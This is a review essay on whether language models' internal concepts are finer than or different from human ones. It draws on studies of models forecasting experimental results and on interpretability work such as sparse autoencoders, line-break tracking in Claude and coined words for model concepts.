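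Luo, Rechardt and colleagues suspect that prediction in neuroscience depends on "many noisy intertwined signals across subfields". If they are right, a model might well have a useful summary of these signals that no neuroscientist has. But it might only add up many weak pieces of evidence, each describable in familiar terms, as in the example of the writer's habits. The test scores are consistent with both possibilities.

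### Predictions from plans written before the results

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to predict the sizes of effects from plans that economists had registered before their studies, so the plans couldn't leak the results. The main sample contained 1,459 effects from 36 papers whose results came out after the training cutoff of at least some of the models. On the 862 effects released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect from the other papers.

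Much of this accuracy requires only ordinary knowledge. Most effects in economics are small, and a model trained on text about many cash-transfer programmes can predict fairly well what another one might do. Predictions also tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer. Vivalt compared the models with statistical baselines, not human forecasters, so the study doesn't show whether economists with the same plans would have done worse.

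In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used a method that stays even closer to human concepts. They asked GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then calculated the effects from the simulated answers. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, which couldn't have been in the training data. With this method, a model can match or outperform forecasters by imitating many kinds of people, each of whom can answer in entirely familiar terms.

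Models have a much smaller advantage over people, or none, in some other fields. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen language models on 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology, which specialists wrote from papers published after March 2025. The questions described each experiment without its outcome. Other experts in the same subfields scored about 20%, and the models scored between 14% and 26%. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on these and getting everything else wrong would score roughly 10%.

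The experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought impossible to answer without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated the outcome. They did better on the questions that the experts considered predictable, but their own ratings didn't identify these questions.

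This seems to conflict with the neuroscience study, where models were more accurate when they were more confident. However, the studies measured confidence differently. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues used the difference in perplexity between two abstracts, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate themselves. A model may contain information about its own accuracy that it doesn't use when asked for a rating. Not every way of asking has this problem, since Vivalt found that effects were harder to predict when the models gave wider ranges for them.

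People still did better than language models at predicting what happened in a classroom. In *Edustories* (2026), a collection of real school cases, human experts predicted the outcome correctly 57% to 64% of the time, and the language models 46% to 58%. The experts were particularly good at recognising long-term success. Teachers may have learned things about children that rarely get into written reports. However, the comparison included fairly small models, and stronger ones might close the gap.

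### Predictions with and without written reasoning

If a model's advantage comes from familiar concepts, writing out its reasoning should often help, because those concepts can be put into words. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, where they trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, the model was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones. When they trained it to write out its reasoning first, it was right on only 48%, slightly worse than without any training.

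The successful model may have learned patterns that its written reasoning couldn't express. Wen and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation. The reasoning they used for training came from GPT-4.1 itself, which was bad at the task, so much of it was probably wrong even when it led to the right answer. A fairer comparison would train the model on good explanations by experienced researchers.

They also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. The system got 64.4% right and the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. Counting only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60.0%, two pairs short of the system, but those experts were chosen after their scores were known. The sample is much too small to estimate the size of the system's advantage.

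The researchers tested many surface cues that the system might have relied on. Its accuracy depended little on which idea was newer, and adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea didn't make the system choose it. The system was slightly biased towards longer descriptions. Experts often preferred a mathematically complicated idea that turned out to be worse, a mistake the system mostly avoided. But avoiding this bias doesn't require a new concept, since a researcher could learn to do the same by recording how often complicated ideas failed.

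With newer models, written reasoning does help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to machine-learning programs and predict how each would affect the program's score. They then ran the changes and analysed 269 of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an $R^2$ of 0.49 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.35 at its lowest. It predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. The three strongest models also did better when they saw the code as well as a description of the idea. This suggests that at least part of their skill comes from working through the problem in ordinary technical terms, though a model's written reasoning may not include everything that influences its answer.

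Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a forecaster who can't tell which ideas will have large effects should predict values closer to the average. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated, regressing them on the outcomes gives a slope equal to their $R^2$. The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, above its $R^2$ of 0.49, so its predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme. The study didn't include human forecasters, and all five models had further training after pretraining, so it can't show whether next-token prediction alone would give a model better judgement about experiments than the people who run them.

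## Whether the concepts inside language models are finer than human ones

A model can correctly guess an experiment's result using either familiar or unfamiliar concepts. Interpretability researchers examine its activations to find out which it uses.

### Clearer concepts, then stranger ones

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, reported in the 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah conjectured that models' concepts would become clearer as the models approached human skill and less familiar once they surpassed it. Hubinger cautioned that this was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

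On this account, very simple models such as linear regressions are easy to understand. Somewhat more powerful ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled versions. With more capacity, the concepts become sharper. Olah had found the image-recognition network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He thought models would stop getting easier to interpret at around human-level performance, when they would move on to concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien". The comparison of the two networks supports only the claim that concepts become clearer as capacity grows.

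Language models are hard to place on this curve because their abilities are uneven. Even GPT-2-small seems to predict the next token better than people do, but it writes far worse. If skill at the training task determines how familiar a model's concepts are, GPT-2-small had passed the peak in 2019, and every better predictor since should have been harder to understand. If general ability determines it, concepts should have become clearer for years after GPT-2 and may only now be getting harder to understand. This distinction matters less for image-recognition networks, which typically learn to reproduce labels that people chose, so a better score largely means closer agreement with human categories.

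There may also be no single peak, since a model could be far ahead of people on surnames and spelling but behind them on the plots of novels. Its concepts for names could then be unfamiliar to people while its concepts for characters' motives are still muddled.

### How Claude predicts the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track its position in a line, one of the most closely traced variables inside a large language model. Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model can lower its loss by predicting where each line will end. A person can see the edge of the page, but the model receives only tokens, which don't come with their lengths.

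In one of the researchers' examples, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word needs ten characters. Only eight remain, so a line break should come first. Claude works this out in roughly four steps:

1. It estimates how many characters have passed since the last line break. Attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, in effect multiply the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer give an estimate with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.
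2. At each line break, it measures the line that has just ended in a similar way, which shows how wide the lines are.
3. It compares the count with the width. Other heads rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with the curve for the width when the line is nearly full. One such head would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so several heads with different offsets work together.
4. It checks whether the next word fits. Late in the network, the number of characters left and the length of the likely next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't.

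The researchers checked that the model uses these quantities. When they removed the six dimensions that contain the character count, the loss rose a lot only where the next token was a line break. When they replaced the activations for a count of 42 characters with those for other counts, Claude changed its prediction about whether the line would end.

Every quantity in these steps has an ordinary name, so readable human concepts explain much of this behaviour. The count is also less exact than one a person could make with a ruler, since probes that read it early in the network were typically off by about five characters. Gurnee and colleagues mention that a model could in principle infer that the original document used letters of different widths and track the line's width in pixels, but they didn't test this. Such a variable would be finer than a character count, but typesetters already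 have the concept.

Claude's variable differs from the human one in unusual cases. The string "@@" marks positions in records of changes to computer code, where it can make sense to start counting from somewhere other than the last line break. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, this disrupted some of the counting heads and the prediction of the line break. Claude may therefore track something closer to "characters since the count last restarted" than to "characters since the last line break". The two counts are the same in nearly all prose. The difference is easy to describe once found, but few people would have thought to look for it.

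### Features that nobody can name

Gurnee and colleagues found the mechanism with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks another model's activations into parts. It approximates each activation $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, and nearly all the weights $f_i$ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature, and usually label it by reading passages in which its weight is high.

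The researchers' dictionary had ten million features. Dozens were vaguely about line breaks, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by reading examples. The differences became clear when they tested the features on artificial text with known line widths. For instance, one feature was active between about 35 and 55 characters into a line, and another between 45 and 65. They had earlier tried to find the mechanism without a dictionary but made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly.

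A feature that nobody can name may be a familiar variable that nobody has recognised yet, so unlabelled features are weak evidence of unfamiliar concepts. A familiar label can also hide an unfamiliar concept. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn that researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in models. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an OpenAI network that matched positive and negative sentiment reasonably well. They would give it its own name, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. If researchers mostly label the features they recognise, those labels will make the model's concepts look more human than they are.

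### A larger dictionary gives finer features

Suppose a model has separate variables for type 2 diabetes, elderly patients and discharge letters, and uses each on its own. A sparse autoencoder with a small dictionary might find these three. One with a much larger dictionary could also have a feature for "discharge letter about an elderly patient with type 2 diabetes". Sparse autoencoders are trained to describe each activation with few active features, so training favors using this one feature in place of the three. The larger dictionary contains a much finer feature, but the model is the same. A researcher could therefore make almost any model appear to have finer concepts than a doctor has by using a larger dictionary.

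Gurnee and colleagues found some of this splitting. Three of their features were all active from about 20 to 45 characters into a line, but one responded to lines of any width, another mainly to wide lines, and the third mainly when the line was about to end. The splitting was limited, since dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. The features were also coarser than the variable they described. Ten features were enough to reconstruct a smooth curve covering 150 different counts, so the number of features would greatly understate how many positions Claude can represent.

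Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether features combine in the way that separate concepts should. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should activate some new features and leave the features for "shovel" active. The researchers built 200 such sequences, with up to five adjectives before a noun, and checked which features were active on the noun. They found that the amount the set of features changed differed substantially from how much people would say the concept had changed. Wide autoencoders did combine features properly on artificial data built from known parts. The main results come from a model with only 270 million parameters, so larger models may behave somewhat differently.

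A better test would measure whether a split affects the model's predictions. If a dictionary contains five features for five kinds of type 2 diabetes, researchers could replace these features with their average and see whether the model gets worse at predicting the rest of each patient's notes. If it does, the model was using distinctions that the single human category leaves out; otherwise, it probably made no use of the split. Specialists would still have to check whether they already draw the same distinctions under other names.

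### Coining words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that people coin new words for the concepts models use. Their proposal assumes that people and machines have different concepts, so it can't also be evidence that they do. They give two good examples, both from games, of unfamiliar concepts that people can acquire. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised top players, and other researchers found chess concepts in AlphaZero that were new to four top grandmasters, who then learned them. But both programs trained on games against themselves, so neither example shows what predicting human text produces.

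They concede that a long enough description in ordinary language might capture any model concept. In their view, a new word is useful because it is short and combines easily with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". A concept can therefore deserve a new word even if existing words can express it.

To create such a word, they add it to a model's vocabulary and adjust only the numbers that represent it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They trained one word to stand for answers that Gemma, a small Google model, rates as good. Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each question, and they trained the word to favour the highest-scoring answers over the lowest. When they used the word to request "extremely" good answers, Gemma scored the results at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they requested "extremely not" good ones. One "extremely" good answer was effusive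 and used rich language. A preference for effusive answers is easy to describe, even if Gemma's standard for a good answer differs from ours.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, asked models to explain such words. They trained a word that made Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked Gemma for synonyms, and one it gave was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, a stronger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would expect "lack" to mean "brief", but brevity itself is a familiar concept.

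The researchers also tested how much of a new word's effect ordinary English could reproduce. For seven concepts, such as flattery, short answers and wrong answers, they measured how far each word moved Gemma from its usual behaviour to the behaviour in the training examples. The new words covered 92% of that distance on average. English descriptions that Gemini compiled from Gemma's own explanations covered nearly as much, 83%, while the best single synonyms covered 39%.

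This is weaker evidence for human-like concepts than it seems, because the researchers chose all seven concepts and could describe them from the start. A failed description isn't evidence of an alien concept either. The description did worst for a word that made Gemma use "like" more often, covering only 32% of the distance, though that concept can be explained in a few words.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a word to stand for answers that Gemini would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. People can define this property, but they would struggle to recognise it by reading. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead. So a model can learn to follow a distinction that people can't easily see. But the distinction comes from another model's probabilities, so the result is only weak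 evidence about whether predicting human writing would reward learning it.

### Robins, penguins and furniture

The most direct comparison with human categories uses psychology experiments from the 1970s. People agree that robins and penguins are both birds, but consider robins much more typical. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) took such judgements from three studies, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the internal representations of more than 40 models.

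The researchers first sorted the items into as many groups as there were human categories, based on how close together the items were in a model's representations. They scored the match between these groups and the human categories from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The score averaged about 0.45 for the models' input representations and about 0.55 at each model's best layer, so the models' groups broadly resemble categories like "bird" and "furniture". Because the researchers fixed the number of groups in advance, the comparison can't show whether a model makes more distinctions than people do.

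The match within categories was much weaker. If a model represented typicality as people do, "robin" would lie closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. For most models trained on next-token prediction, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15. BERT, an older kind of model that learns to fill in missing words, reached 0.38. The correlations were possibly low because typicality matters little for predicting text. To predict the words around "penguin", it helps to know about ice and fish, but it hardly helps to know how typical a bird it is.

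Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning more aggressively than people and lose nuance as a result. They base this on the score

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D,$$

where $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is, $D$ is the average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A lower score counts as more efficient, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories.

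This part of the argument seems weak to me as evidence about nuance.

The method used to form the models' groups searches for groups with a small $D$, which gives those groups an advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes. The score also differs from the next-token loss, and Shani and colleagues found no correlation between the score and the models' results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

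Bolik and colleagues tested whether a different measure of similarity would reveal more human-like structure. They replaced distance with the share of sparse-autoencoder features that two words have in common. This measure matched human categories no better, and its correlation with typicality was close to zero for most categories. The weak match on typicality therefore doesn't come only from the way Shani and colleagues measured distance.

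A model may contain distinctions that don't show up in its main groupings. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) compared models with a human scheme of 28 emotions. The strongest division inside the models had only two groups, roughly pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Fear and nervousness usually ended up together, though the people who labelled the original data agreed relatively little about nervousness. By this measure, the models' concepts are much coarser than the human scheme. But according to the paper, grouping tests whether emotions form separate regions, while a probe tests whether the information is there at all. A model could keep fear and nervousness close together and still use the difference to predict the next word.

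Other 2026 studies found that models' concepts seem to differ from human ones without being clearly finer or coarser. According to *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026), some models represent categories weakly and often substitute associations. When a word had no opposite, they tended to give an associated word rather than no answer. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences agreed fairly well with people's, but the pattern of similarities between sentences agreed less, so a model can give human-like answers while organising the material differently. For sarcastic sentences, the correlation between Llama's pattern and the human one was almost zero.

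### Whether better models have more human concepts

If Olah was right, models' concepts should become closer to human ones as models improve, and later diverge. Recent results point in both directions. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026), 20 people and five models rated 766 words on ten dimensions, such as emotion, space and causality. Larger models came closer to the human ratings. The largest gaps were in emotion, social content and whether something is alive. Human and model ratings explained about equally well how listeners' brain activity followed a storyteller's, but the pattern found with larger models' ratings overlapped more with the one found with human ratings. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports that a larger model's word associations were much more typical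 of people than those of medium-sized models.

By contrast, in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026), larger models generally did slightly worse at matching human judgements of how similar two sentences are. The match improved when training gave more weight to concepts. One would expect this if predicting exact tokens also rewards distinctions that matter little to meaning, such as the one between "percent" and "per cent".

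These studies measured different things, and comparing finished models mixes the effect of better prediction with differences in data and design. Hong and colleagues also used chat models, which may have learned during later training to give the ratings people expect. Shani and colleagues avoided most of these problems by following a single base model, OLMo-7B, through 57 snapshots of its training. Over the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, the model's match with human categories rose from almost zero to about 0.45, roughly 80% of its final value, and then kept rising slowly.

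OLMo-7B probably became better than people at next-token prediction early in this process, since a 125-million-parameter model had already beaten every player in the 2022 comparison. If surpassing people at that task made concepts less human, the match should then have fallen, but it kept rising. This is fairly good evidence, at least for everyday categories, against the version of Olah's conjecture in which skill at next-token prediction determines the peak. It doesn't test the version based on general ability, because OLMo-7B is well below people at many other tasks.

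Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become superhuman. They note that one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's answer, in ways nobody yet knows how to reason about. Such failures show that a model processes text differently from people, but a fragile use of familiar concepts could cause them as easily as unfamiliar concepts could.

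Models could match human categories more and more closely and still have finer concepts. If a model divided birds into fifty groups that no ornithologist has described, all fifty could still lie close together and far from furniture, and the model would score just as well on "bird". To detect the extra groups, researchers would have to look for distinctions within the human category and test whether the model uses them. The models most likely to have such distinctions are also the hardest for outsiders to study. Shani and colleagues had to leave out GPT-5 and Claude because their method needs access to a model's internal representations, which the companies don't release.
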